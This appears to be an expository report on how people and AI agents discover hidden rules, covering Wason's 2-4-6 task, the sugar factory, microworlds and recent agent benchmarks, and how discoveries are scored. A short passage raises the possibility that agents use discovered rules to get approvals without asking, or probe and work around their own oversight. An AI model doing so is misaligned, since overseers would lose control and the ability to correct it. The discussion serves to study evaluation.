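# Measuring how AI agents discover hidden rules and constraints through interaction

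## What a rule-discovery test is

In a rule-discovery test, an examiner picks a secret rule, and a person or an AI system tries to find it by trying things and watching what happens. Psychologists have used such tests since the 1950s, mostly to study how people handle evidence. AI researchers now give them to AI systems, which increasingly work in settings whose rules nobody has explained to them. The classic test needs a sheet of paper and three numbers, while newer ones can involve dozens of rules and hundreds of actions.

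### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the classic rule-discovery test at University College London. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports how 29 psychology undergraduates did on it. The experimenter told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, the student wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and the experimenter said whether each set fitted. Students announced a rule when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, the experimenter said so and the student carried on until they got it right, gave up or reached 45 minutes.

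The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. One student, a woman of 25 in her third year, found it in nine minutes with these nine triples:

| Triple | The reason she gave | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 12-24-36 | last digits are even and go up in twos | yes |
| 8-10-12 | even numbers going up in twos | yes |
| 2-6-10 | even numbers going up in fours | yes |
| 6-4-2 | even numbers going down in twos | no |
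| 2-6-8 | even numbers ascending | yes |
| 8-54-98 | even numbers ascending | yes |
| 1-17-23 | ascending numbers | yes |
| 1-18-23 | ascending numbers | yes |
| 1-2-3 | ascending numbers | yes |

Another student, a 19-year-old first-year, tried 1-3-5, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103. She was told that each one fit the rule, and she announced that the rule was adding two, but that was wrong. She then tried 1-5-9, which also fit, and announced that the middle number is the mean of the outer two. This was also wrong. After three more triples of the same kind, all of which fit, she announced that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two. This is the rule she had just given up, in different words. She stopped at 45 minutes without finding the answer.

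Her trouble was more typical than the first student's success. Of the 29 students, six got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced anything. Ten of the 22 were right on their second try. By the end, 21 of the 29 had found the rule, according to the summary in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper also tested eleven language models on the same kind of puzzle and found that most of them tested their guesses in much the same way as the students.

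### The parts of the test

The *hidden rule* is the regularity that the examiner withholds. A *hypothesis* is a student's current idea of what that rule might be. Each triple is a *probe*, an action taken to learn something, and the yes or no answer is the *feedback*. Wason thought of the task as a small model of science, with a triple standing for an experiment and the answer for its result.

Unlike in earlier tasks, the students in his task had to make up the probes themselves. In experiments that Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin published in 1956, people looked for a rule that sorted 81 designs. All the designs were laid out in front of them, so they could notice one they had not thought about, and it could suggest another possibility. The students had no such display of triples, so a student with a wrong idea could keep producing examples of it without ever finding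 one that contradicted it.

The number of probes or actions that the examiner allows is the *budget*. Wason set a loose one. He asked for as few triples as possible but fixed no number, and he limited announcements only by time. Had he stopped everyone after one announcement, the success rate would have been 21%. It was 55% after two and 72% by the end of the allotted time. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports a similar first-attempt success rate, about 20%, across several decades of studies. In its own rerun of the task, 22 of the 60 people who got no special training found the rule within three announcements. A success rate on the 2-4-6 task, or an AI system's score on a similar test, is therefore meaningful only when the budget is stated.

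### Positive and negative tests

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) supplied the terms that most later work uses for the students' choices. A *positive test* is a probe that should fit the rule if the current hypothesis is correct, and a *negative test* is one that should not. For someone who believes the rule is "increasing by two", 6-8-10 is a positive test and 2-4-7 is a negative test.

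Let H be the set of triples that fit the hypothesis and T the set that fit the true rule. A positive test picks a triple from H and can refute the hypothesis only if that triple is outside T. Every triple that increases by two is also an increasing triple, so here H lies entirely inside T and every positive test will get the answer yes. A negative test picks a triple from outside H and refutes the hypothesis if that triple is in T, as 2-4-7 is.

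Wason chose 2-4-6 as the opening example so that people's first hypotheses would be narrower than the true rule. When a hypothesis is too broad instead, positive tests expose the error, which is why Klayman and Ha defend positive testing as a sound general habit.

A negative test, meaning a triple that doesn't fit the subject's hypothesis, can get either a yes or a no. The triple 6-4-2 gets a no, but someone who believes the rule is "increasing by two" expects that answer and keeps the belief. An unexpected yes refutes a belief that is too narrow. The first student got one at her seventh triple, when she was working with "even numbers ascending" and heard that 1-17-23 fitted. The same triple was a positive test of the new idea she wrote beside it, "ascending numbers". Because a probe is positive or negative only relative to a hypothesis, classifying probes requires knowing what the subject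 believed when making them, which Wason learned from the subjects' written reasons.

For each student, Wason then counted the triples that were incompatible with the stated reasons and those that were compatible. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong first time. This is only roughly the ratio of negative to positive tests, because Wason checked each reason against all the later triples as well as the one it came with.

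The gap is large, but two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence about good reasoning. Some of it follows from the way Wason built the task, because before announcing anything, a student whose idea was too narrow could learn that it was wrong only by hearing yes to a triple outside it. The six also tried more triples before announcing, 8.0 on average against 3.68, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of choosing better triples from the effect of trying more. Branchini and colleagues come closer to separating them, and their results show that the choice of triples matters independently of the number, at least on this task. They trained 60 people to list the properties of the opening triple and then try the opposite of each. Of the trained group, 78% found the rule, against 37% of the untrained group, and they used fewer triples before each announcement.

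Evans and Johnson-Laird (2003), in *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*, recall that the psychologist Norman Wetherick objected almost immediately that the task tricked people, because the opening example points so strongly to even numbers and steps of two that a sensible person will follow it. Wason replied some years later that he had mainly been interested in what people did once the evidence seemed to support their guess, not in whether they found the rule. In a follow-up, he asked people who had announced a wrong rule how they could find out if they were wrong, and most said they would keep producing examples that fitted it.

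Wetherick had a point about the success rate, which would have been different with a different opening triple. Wason's reply is still a good one, because it concerns whether subjects tested their ideas sensibly, which the same session can also measure. That result is separate from whether they found the right rule, since a lucky guesser can find it without testing ideas well.

### From students to AI agents

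In AI versions of the test, the *model* is the trained system itself, such as a language model that takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps and receives the results of its actions. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, such as a game, a database or a simulated laboratory. The *harness* is the software between the model and the environment that shows the model the environment's state, keeps the model's memory and carries out its actions.

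Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an evaluation of an agent tests the harness and the model together. Wason's students had something like a harness in their record sheet, which kept every triple, reason and answer in view. Wason provided it because he thought that having to remember them would interfere with a test of reasoning. An agent whose harness discards the early results of a long session takes a different and harder test than one with the same model and a harness that keeps them.

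The guide also separates the transcript, which is the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A test of rule discovery needs both, because the outcome can show that an agent completed the task, but only the record of its probes and statements can show whether it understood the hidden rule.

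Rule discovery matters to people who build or buy agents partly because some agents do research, where finding an unknown regularity is the job. Anthropic lists research agents among the types that companies now deploy at scale. A probably more common reason is office software. Companies that run their operations on a platform such as ServiceNow add their own business rules, so that a change to one field updates another, creates a record or starts an approval. An agent that knows the platform still doesn't know these rules, and so cannot predict what its own actions will do. *World of Workflows* (Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on such a system, argues that a reliable agent has to query the system actively to learn its business rules.

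In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested rule discovery by writing 25 rules into a live ServiceNow system with nine tables. One rule sets an approval's sequence number to 99 when somebody rejects it; another recomputes a line's total when its quantity changes. The agent edits a record, looks for changes that it did not make, and writes down the rule it infers. Its notation could express 20 of the 25 rules, and agents running on three different models recovered between 14 and 17 of those 20. That is a respectable score, but the agents could also read the rule definitions while they explored, so it is weak evidence of how they would do in a system that hides its rules completely.

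The agents' errors were mostly missed rules that they had never probed, and they seldom misread a rule they had probed. When the researchers turned off one rule without telling the agents, all three edited the fields that used to trigger it, didn't get the expected effect, and still kept the rule in their notes.

### Rules of the world and constraints on the agent

The hidden rules discussed so far have been facts about how things work, such as "This door needs a key." A prohibition, such as "You may not open this door," is different, even though an agent might have to discover either kind by acting.

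Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes the same distinction using examples from driving. A concrete barrier is a physical constraint because it stops a car whatever the driver wants. A red light is a norm: the driver is not allowed to go through it and may face a penalty for doing so, but nothing physically stops the car. In this report, *constraint* means a restriction on what an agent may do, whether or not anything physically stops it, and *rule of the world* means a regularity in how the environment responds. A locked door can be both if somebody locked it to keep the agent out.

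The difference between a rule of the world and a constraint affects measurement in three ways. First, trying a door is a quick and sensible way to learn whether it needs a key, but if the door is forbidden, trying it may already be a violation. An agent that experiments freely, as Wason wished his students had, can therefore break a constraint while learning it. Second, feedback about constraints is less reliable. A door that needs a key stays shut every time an agent tries it without one, whereas a forbidden door may open with no sign that anything is wrong. Third, knowing a constraint isn't enough to determine what counts as good performance. An agent that learns that a door needs a key should go and find the key. If it learns that it may not open the door, it can stay out, ask for permission or look for a window, and its discovery score would be the same in all three cases.

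Even the benchmark of Mishra and colleagues contains a rule that could fall on either side. When a request's total goes above 1,000, the system marks the request as approved. In the test, an agent earns credit for finding this rule and predicting its effect. In a real company, an agent that found it would also know how to get a request approved without asking anybody. Anthropic describes a milder case that actually happened. In a flight-booking test, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The test counted this as a failure, but Anthropic thought the result was better for the customer. The two judgements differ on what the agent was entitled to do with its discovery.

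Many of the constraints that matter most are part of *oversight*, the monitoring, permissions and review that people apply to an agent. Oversight has regularities, such as which actions need sign-off, which logs somebody reads and what sets off an alarm. An agent could in principle learn these through one probe at a time, the way the students learned about rising numbers.

Two questions remain. The first is how an examiner can measure whether an agent has discovered a hidden rule and how well it searched. The second is whether an agent that is good at this also becomes good at finding the rules of its own oversight and, if so, whether it follows them or works around them. The 2-4-6 task is relevant only to the first question, and the examiner must still decide what counts as a discovery, because a student who could sort every triple correctly might announce the wrong rule.

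## Deciding what counts as having discovered the rule

Wason asked his students to announce the rule. If he had asked for a triple that fit the rule and contained the number 50, some students who failed would have passed. The first-year student who kept announcing versions of "adding two" could have written 48-50-52. Examiners commonly choose among five measures of success.

| Measure | What the subject has to do | How it can mislead |
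|---|---|---|
| Stating the rule | Say or write what the rule is | Some people can use a rule that they can't put into words, and the examiner may misjudge the wording |
| Predicting new cases | Say what will happen in situations the subject has not met | A wrong rule can give mostly right answers |
| Using the rule | Reach a goal that the examiner sets once the exploring is over | Simple habits may reach the goal, and a subject who knows the rule may plan badly |
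| Noticing a change | Say when the environment stopped following the old rule | The subject may never do anything that triggers the changed part |
| Winning | Do well at the environment's own task while still learning it | Luck or experience of similar games may be enough |

These measures can disagree about the same person. The best-known case comes from two Oxford psychologists, Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent.

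### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, put people in charge of small simulated systems, one of which was a sugar factory. On each trial the manager chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory made, and chose again. The job was to bring output to a target and hold it there. Nobody explained how workers and sugar were related. Fum and Stocco (2003), in *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning*, write the relation as

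$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1} + \varepsilon$$

where $W_t$ is the present workforce in hundreds, $P_t$ is the resulting output in thousands of tons, $P_{t-1}$ is the output on the trial before, and $\varepsilon$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both W and P run from 1 to 12, and any output that would fall outside those limits becomes 1 or 12.

The task is difficult because each output depends on the previous one. Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons and the manager, wanting 9,000, hires 900 workers. Ignoring the random term, output jumps to 12,000. If the manager keeps the same 900 workers, output drops back to 6,000 and continues to alternate between the two levels until the workforce changes. The right workforce corresponds to the midpoint between the last output and the target, which here is 750 workers. Hiring 700 or 800 will also do, because experimenters count anything within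 1,000 tons of the target as a hit. The equation implies that a manager who knew it could hit a 9,000-ton target on about five trials in six.

Practice made Berry and Broadbent's participants better at running the factory but did not improve their answers to a written questionnaire about how it worked. In a typical question, the workforce rose from 600 to 900 after an output of 6,000 tons, and participants had to give the next output. Dienes and Berry, in a 1997 review of this research, report that when experimenters asked people to write down how they had controlled the system, many left the question blank and protested that they couldn't put it into words. Others wrote that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the sugar level, which is true but would not help anybody else run the factory.

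Detailed verbal instruction about the system had the opposite effect, improving participants' answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control when participants also had to talk aloud as they worked, but talking aloud without the instruction had no effect.

An examiner who looked only at sugar output in Berry and Broadbent's factory study would have concluded that practice teaches people how the factory works and instruction doesn't. Looking only at the questionnaire would have led to the opposite conclusion. Berry and Broadbent also reported that the better managers tended to give worse answers. Broadbent's group came to think that people learn both deliberately, with results they can report, and passively, with results they can't.

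### Why practice left the answers unchanged

A less dramatic explanation, suggested by Broadbent himself and two colleagues in 1986, is that people might be building a lookup table that links particular situations to particular responses. A manager with such a table knows that hiring 800 workers worked the last time output was 7,000, and doesn't need to know the general relation. Dienes and Berry describe a test of this by Marescaux, Luc and Karnas, who let people run the factory for 60 trials and then asked how many workers they would hire in various situations. People did better when the situation came from their own session and the target was the one they had practised. They did badly when the experimenters had made up the situation at random. In a similar experiment by Dienes and Fahey, people did no better than chance on situations they had not seen.

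Part of the trouble with the original questionnaire was thus that it asked people to predict an output, whereas running the factory requires choosing an input. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, found another problem. Without the random term, the factory's behavior fits in a table of 144 cells, one for each pairing of a previous output with a workforce. Good managers get near the target and stay there, so they keep seeing the same few cells. The questions came from the whole table, so bad managers, who had visited more of it, had seen more of the answers.

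They tested this on 38 students at the University of Bonn, who averaged 7.6 hits in their first 30 trials and about 9 in the next 30. Knowing the equation would have given about 25, so the students had learned rather little. In the second set of trials, students who had seen more different cells had fewer hits (a correlation of −0.40) and more correct answers (0.37), as we would expect if the argument is right. The results of a second experiment, with 81 students, fit the argument less well. Students who got a new target every 20 trials saw more cells than those with a fixed target, 39.5 on average against 31.1, but answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly, 8.2 against 9.7, so wide experience evidently isn't enough on its own.

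Fum and Stocco asked whether anybody needs to learn about particular situations at all. They wrote a computer model that ran the factory using a handful of habits, such as repeating a choice that had just worked, picking a workforce close to the target number, and hiring more workers when output was too low. The model had no equation and hardly used any memory of past situations. It only learned which habits worked. With a target of 9,000 tons it made 7.0 hits in the first phase and 8.8 in the second, while people made 7.3 and 9.3. With a target of 3,000 tons both the model and the people did considerably better, because the factory's limits and random term make some targets easier to hit.

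Changing the goal, an obvious test of whether someone has only memorised responses, would not have revealed that this model knew nothing about the equation. After practising at 9,000 tons and switching to 3,000, the model made 12.1 hits. People who made the same switch made 12.8, almost as many as the 13.2 made by people who had aimed for 3,000 all along. Anyone who scores an agent on reaching goals should therefore test a few programs that follow crude habits on the same goals and publish their scores too, so that readers can tell how much of the agent's score requires the rule.

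### The robot tank and the two searches

In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, Klahr and Dunbar (1988) used a task in which people did have to work out a rule and state it. They taught people the ordinary commands of a programmable toy tank called BigTrak, then asked them to find out what an unexplained key marked RPT did by writing programs that used it. The key took a number, N, and repeated the last N steps of the program once. The experimenters never told anyone whether their answer was right, so each person also had to decide when the evidence was good enough to stop.

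The choice of program determines which ideas about RPT N a test can rule out. Someone might think that RPT N repeats the whole program N times, or that it repeats the last step N times. A program with a single step followed by RPT 1 cannot distinguish these ideas from each other or from the true rule, because all three predict one extra step. A program with three different steps followed by RPT 2 can distinguish them, because the tank would make six extra moves under the first idea, the same move twice under the second, and two different moves under the true rule.

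Klahr and Dunbar asked people to work out what a key on a programmable tank did. They described discovery as two searches that guide each other, one among hypotheses about the key and one among experiments, which were programs to run on the tank. Some subjects, whom they called theorists, worked mainly by searching for hypotheses, while others, the experimenters, worked mainly by trying programs and looking for a pattern in the results. In a second study, people first had to think of possible rules without touching the tank. Those who didn't think of the right rule then found it later only by generalising from the results of their programs.

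This helps interpret failures. An agent that states the wrong rule may never have thought of the right one, or may have thought of it but never run the probe that would have singled it out. Asking the agent to list possible rules before it acts, as in the second study, is an easy way to tell these cases apart. The account may be incomplete, though. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) added a search for ways of representing the data and another for kinds of experiment. An agent that has to work out which coloured squares on a screen make up one object is searching for a representation before it can form any hypothesis about what the object does.

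### AutumnBench: testing without asking for the rule

Some recent evaluations of AI agents don't ask the agent to state the rules. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, argue that answers in ordinary language are too informal to grade automatically, and that using a formal notation makes it hard to compare different kinds of agents, including people, fairly. They want to test an agent's *world model*, its internal picture of how an environment works, by what the agent can do with it.

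Their protocol, WorldTest, has two phases. In the first, the agent explores an environment with no goal and no reward. It can reset the environment to its starting state at any time, and it decides when to move on. In the second, it is given a goal in a modified version of the environment. The agent knows from the start what type of task is coming but not the details.

AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, which include arcade-style games, a simulation of plant growth and the strategy game Nim. In 17 of them chance plays a part, so the same action can have different results. Each world comes with three tasks, making 129 in all:

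- In the prediction task, the agent watches a sequence with parts of the picture hidden and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- In change detection, one of the world's rules changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to name the first moment at which this happened. A late answer earns part of the mark and an early one earns nothing.
- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and it can no longer reset.

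Change detection is the most unusual of the three. To do it well, an agent needs some expectation of what the old rule would have produced and must be willing to drop that expectation. The agents that Mishra and colleagues tested on ServiceNow had trouble dropping it, and kept a rule in their notes after it had been disabled.

Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a Qwen3 model. People outperformed all five on every type of task and in every environment. When exploring, people spent about an eighth of their distinct actions on resets and another eighth on waiting, while every model spent less than 7% on the two together. The figures for waiting are hard to compare, because the interface recorded a wait whenever a person did nothing, whereas a model had to select waiting as an action. Claude never reset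 in 31 of the 43 worlds. When the test phase contradicted a rule that a model had inferred, the model often identified the conflict but still answered according to the old rule.

The size of the gap is somewhat suspect. Twenty people tried each problem, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results. On a problem marked only right or wrong, five successes are enough for a perfect human score. Each model had one attempt. The researchers chose the 80th percentile because many online participants don't try very hard. That is a fair reason, but it means the study compares an engaged, rather successful person with an average run of a model. It doesn't show how often a typical person beats a typical model.

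### The Oracle benchmark: outputs for new inputs

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores agents mostly on prediction. Its benchmark, Oracle, has 96 black boxes, each a hidden function that turns an input into an output. An agent can try any valid inputs for a fixed number of turns, 10 or 20 in the main experiments. It then has to give the outputs for inputs it did not try. One of the simplest functions replaces each letter with its place in the alphabet. An agent that has seen "abc" become 1 2 3 should be able to predict that "DoG" becomes 4 15 7.

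The boxes come in six types, and a single accuracy figure covers different achievements. For ciphers, logic circuits, computer programs and moving objects, the agent predicts outputs. In the puzzles, it has to find a hidden answer, such as a secret number, though the way the puzzle responds may be obvious. In the games, it plays against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and its accuracy is its score divided by the best possible score. For example, if an opponent at rock, paper, scissors plays only paper and scissors, equally often, a player who always chooses scissors never loses. An agent could settle on scissors because it kept winning, without noticing that the opponent never plays rock.

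The agent learns after each test answer whether it was right, and can use that in later answers. Yin and colleagues intended this so that agents could go on learning, but it makes the test questions extra probes. An examiner who wants to know what the agent had understood by the end of its exploration should withhold the results until the test is over. The benchmark also allows multiple attempts at each question. Yin and colleagues write 20@2 for 20 turns of exploration and two attempts at each question. If an output can only be 0 or 1, a 20@2 score would be worthless, because an agent told that its first answer is wrong then knows the right one.

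Yin and colleagues tested 19 models, and OpenAI's o3 did best. It came first in five of the six types with 10 turns of exploration, averaged over 70% on most of the easy boxes, and got about 40% on most of the hard ones. Yin and colleagues concluded that language models in general could not plan their exploration well or adapt it to what they had seen. The 2026 conference version, *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, repeats that conclusion on the same 19 models.

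### What newer agents have done

The general conclusions of both studies are now out of date. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on other collections of unfamiliar games. In their harness, also called Schema, the agent writes its idea of the rules as a computer program. The harness runs the program against everything the agent has seen so far and reports each mismatch. It can also use the program to search for a plan. When the agent carries out the plan, the harness stops it at the first result the program did not predict.

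On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the model Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on RHAE in an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in Schema. RHAE compares an agent's number of actions with that of people new to the games. On the 21 public games of DiG-bench, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort won 19 with a basic harness and all 21 with Schema. One of those games is close to Wason's task with a prediction test at the end: the agent asks whether strings of its own choosing satisfy a hidden rule, then has to classify new strings, losing a life for each mistake. These results don't show how the same models would score on AutumnBench or Oracle, but they make it hard to argue that language models as such can't explore and revise their ideas. They also suggest that the harness caused a good part of the earlier failures.

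Schema also provides a modern parallel to Berry and Broadbent's instructed participants, who could answer questions about the factory but ran it no better. The researchers switched off the planning tool for one level of an ARC-AGI-3 game. The agent started the level with a program that had correctly reproduced all 252 transitions it was checked on, but took 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 when it had the tool. Judging by the number of actions would suggest that the agent without the tool understood the game much less well, but its predictions give no reason to think so.

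### Marking a stated rule

If the examiner does ask for the rule, a person or program has to mark the answer. The strictest standard is logical equivalence, which requires the stated rule to give the same result as the true one in every possible case. By this standard, "The first number is the smallest and the last is the largest" is a correct answer to Wason's puzzle, although it doesn't mention order. A computer can check every case if there are few enough. Otherwise someone has to prove the equivalence, which requires both rules to be in a formal language, and no method can determine for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Translating an agent's English into a formal language can also introduce mistakes. Having the agent answer in a fixed notation avoids the translation, but the notation may be unable to express the rule, as with five of the 25 ServiceNow rules.

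Testing for equivalence also requires the examiner to define what the rule includes. Suppose a manager of the sugar factory says that output is twice the workforce minus the last output, but doesn't mention that output always stays between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. Those limits determine the result in exactly 72 of the table's 144 cells. Most people would say the manager had discovered the rule, a strict marker would fail the manager, and a marker who checked the table cell by cell would give 50%. The examiner should decide in advance whether the limits are part of the rule, and should tell the agent.

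The second method is to sample cases and count how often the stated rule and the true rule agree. It gives partial credit and works for any rule that somebody can apply, but the score depends heavily on the sample. Wason's rule, for example, is that the three numbers must be in increasing order. If each number is drawn at random from 1 to 100, only about 16% of triples fit. Almost none fit the wrong rule "adding two", so it agrees with the true rule about 84% of the time. The rule "no triple ever fits" gets the same score. If the examiner instead makes half the sample fit the true rule, both wrong rules drop to about 50%.

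Rules that are almost right are harder to catch. "The numbers never go down" differs from the true rule only on the 1% of random triples that contain a tie and never fall, such as 4-4-9. If a stated rule is wrong on a fraction d of cases, the chance that n random cases will expose it is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. When d is 1%, 20 cases give an 18% chance, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. It is far more efficient to choose cases on which likely wrong answers differ from the true rule. Here, a single triple like 4-4-9 would expose the error.

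The reverse mistake is to infer from an agent's own correct predictions that it has discovered a rule it never stated. In the benchmark ZendoWorld, for example, agents label new cases correctly more often than they recover the rule. Schema's check establishes that a stated rule fits everything the agent has observed, but such a rule can still be wrong. The first-year student in Wason's study announced the wrong rule, "adding two", after it had fitted every triple she tried.

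Psychologists have also tested people's stated rules by having someone else follow them. Dienes and Berry describe several such experiments with artificial grammars, which are hidden rules about the order of letters in a string. In one, Mathews and colleagues had people write instructions for telling good strings from bad, then gave the instructions to others who had never seen the training examples. The followers did better than chance but always worse than the writers. Because a follower may misread good instructions or improve on bad ones, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry applied people's stated rules by simulation instead. The rules classified 53% of strings correctly, compared with 63% for the people themselves. Guessing gives 50%, so the stated rules accounted for only 3 of the 13 percentage points by which people beat chance.

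The missing ten points may still have been within people's reach. Dulany and colleagues asked people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and those marks accounted for their performance almost completely. Open questions are a poor way to find out what someone knows. Timing also matters. When Stanley and colleagues had managers of the sugar factory write instructions after every ten trials, the instructions began to help other people only about four rounds after the writers' own scores had risen. To get a fair statement from an agent, an examiner should ask specific questions as well as an open one, and ask again later in the session.

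The last method is to show a language model the true rule and the agent's answer and ask whether they match. This works with any wording and costs little. Warrier and colleagues list DiscoveryWorld, a 2024 benchmark of simulated scientific research, among the tests that use it. However, the judge may respond to how the answer sounds. It may accept "the numbers follow an upward pattern", which could mean several rules, or reject the correct answer about the smallest and largest numbers because it looks unfamiliar. An agent that lists three possible rules may also get credit if one is right, unless the judge's instructions forbid it.

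Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the result when discoveries are rare. Suppose 10% of agents' answers are correct, and the judge accepts all of these along with 5% of the wrong ones. It will accept 14.5% of answers, and nearly a third of the discoveries it reports will be false. The examiner can estimate both error rates by giving the judge answers already known to be right or wrong, including odd but correct paraphrases and near misses such as "never go down". If the agent can write its rule as a program, the examiner can run that program on well-chosen cases instead of using a judge.

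## Building the hidden world

Even a careful marking scheme can't show that an agent discovered a rule if the agent can win without it or read about it before the test. Both problems come from the environment. Psychologists have been building artificial worlds for people to explore since the 1970s, and many of the difficulties they ran into also occur in tests of AI agents.

### Large microworlds

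Wason's task has one rule and no objects. In 1977 and 1978 the American psychologists Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney published experiments that were closer to laboratory work. Students fired particles towards shapes in an artificial universe on a computer screen, and tried to work out its laws from how the particles behaved. The shapes differed in features such as form and brightness. The later universe was much harder, and no student worked out all its laws. This is a risk for anyone building a test, because when every participant fails, the success rate cannot distinguish good experimenters from bad ones.

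A *microworld* is a small simulated system, with its own laws, that a person explores by acting on it. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's best-known microworld, Lohhausen, simulated a town. Dörner and Funke (2017) recall in *Complex Problem Solving* that it had more than 2,000 variables, and that untrained students governed it as mayor for ten simulated years over ten hours. Intelligence tests did not predict who governed well. The successful mayors stayed calm and could switch easily between analysing details and looking at the whole.

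Most other microworlds were smaller. Tailorshop, which has about 20 variables, puts the subject in charge of a shirt manufacturer. In the usual procedure, described in *When Less Is Less* (Funke, Fischer and Holt, 2017), the subject explores for six simulated months by buying machines, hiring workers and setting prices, then tries to make the company as valuable as possible in a second run of twelve months.

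Large worlds bring out behavior that a puzzle about three numbers would not. According to Dörner and Funke, people overwhelmed by a complex system test their hypotheses less, take more risks and break more rules. Such observations were hard to turn into a score.

### Why the scores were hard to interpret

A mayor has many aims, and nobody tells her how to weigh them. If she reduces unemployment but runs up a debt, whether she did well depends on what she was trying to do. In *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, Süß and Kretzschmar (2018) therefore question whether any objective score is valid when the goals are vague.

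A ten-hour session also yields only one result per person. Splitting a run into months doesn't produce independent results, because each month depends on decisions made in earlier months. In an extreme example from Funke and colleagues, a manager sets up the shirt company perfectly in the first month, does nothing afterwards and still gets full marks every month.

They aimed this example at a 2015 study in which Samuel Greiff and colleagues had treated groups of months as separate measurements. Greiff, Stadler and colleagues (2017), in *Sometimes More is Too Much*, replied that they had scored the monthly *changes* in the company's value. Earlier work, partly by the same critics, had recommended this method on the grounds that the changes are not correlated from month to month. Greiff's team added that after 30 years of research Tailorshop still had no standard version and no standard scoring.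 This confusion affects results, with the correlation between Tailorshop performance and reasoning ability at 0.24 in the disputed study and 0.76 and 0.86 in two similar ones.

Prior knowledge caused more trouble, because someone with a business degree has an advantage at Tailorshop even if they discover less about it than another player. Performance on one microworld was also a poor predictor of performance on another, so it was unclear what skill good performance measured.

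A noisy score correlates weakly with any other measure, so the missing correlation with intelligence tests did not necessarily mean that microworlds measured a separate ability, as early researchers had thought. In a later meta-analysis that Süß and Kretzschmar cite, the average correlation with general intelligence was 0.34 for realistic microworlds and 0.58 for small artificial ones. They attribute the gap partly to the better reliability of the small systems and partly to prior knowledge being no help in them.

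Repeated runs are much more practical with AI agents than with people. Greiff and colleagues thought it impractical to have people repeat Tailorshop, because each run takes an hour or more and people learn from the previous one. An agent can start the same world afresh a hundred times if its harness clears its memory between runs. This removes most of the noise, but it still measures performance only in that world.

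### Small systems of equations

Many psychologists use a large number of small worlds. MicroDYN, the most common such test, consists of systems with up to three inputs and three outputs, linked by linear equations. As *Complex problem solving* (Schoppek and Fischer, 2015) describes, the subject explores a system, draws what they have learned as a causal diagram, then tries to steer the outputs to given targets. Each system takes about five minutes. The labels are uninformative. In a system about coaching handball, for example, the inputs have names like "training A", so knowing the sport doesn't help.

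The following system is of the same type, with inputs A and B and outputs X and Y:

$$X_{t+1} = X_t + 2A_t$$

$$Y_{t+1} = 0.5\,Y_t + A_t + 3B_t$$

X keeps its value and rises by twice A. Y loses half its value every round and gains A plus three times B. The subject sees only the numbers. Suppose they know that each new output is a weighted sum of the current outputs and inputs, but don't know the weights:

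$$X_{t+1} = p_1X_t + q_1Y_t + r_1A_t + s_1B_t$$

$$Y_{t+1} = p_2X_t + q_2Y_t + r_2A_t + s_2B_t$$

There are eight weights, and each round provides one equation for X and one for Y, so the subject needs at least four rounds. Starting from X = 10 and Y = 80, these four are enough:

| Round | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 → 10 | 80 → 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 → 10 | 40 → 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 → 30 | 20 → 20 |
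| 4 | 0 | 10 | 30 → 30 | 20 → 40 |

In the first two rounds, the subject leaves both inputs at zero. For Y, these rounds give 10p₂ + 80q₂ = 40 and 10p₂ + 40q₂ = 20. Solving these equations gives q₂ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0, so Y halves by itself and X has no effect on it. The same step for X gives p₁ = 1 and q₁ = 0.

In round 3 the subject uses only A. X rises to 30 instead of staying at 10, so each unit of A adds 2 to X. Y stays at 20 instead of falling to 10, so each unit of A also adds 1 to Y. In round 4 the subject uses only B. X doesn't change, and Y reaches 40 instead of falling to 10, so each unit of B adds 3 to Y and nothing to X.

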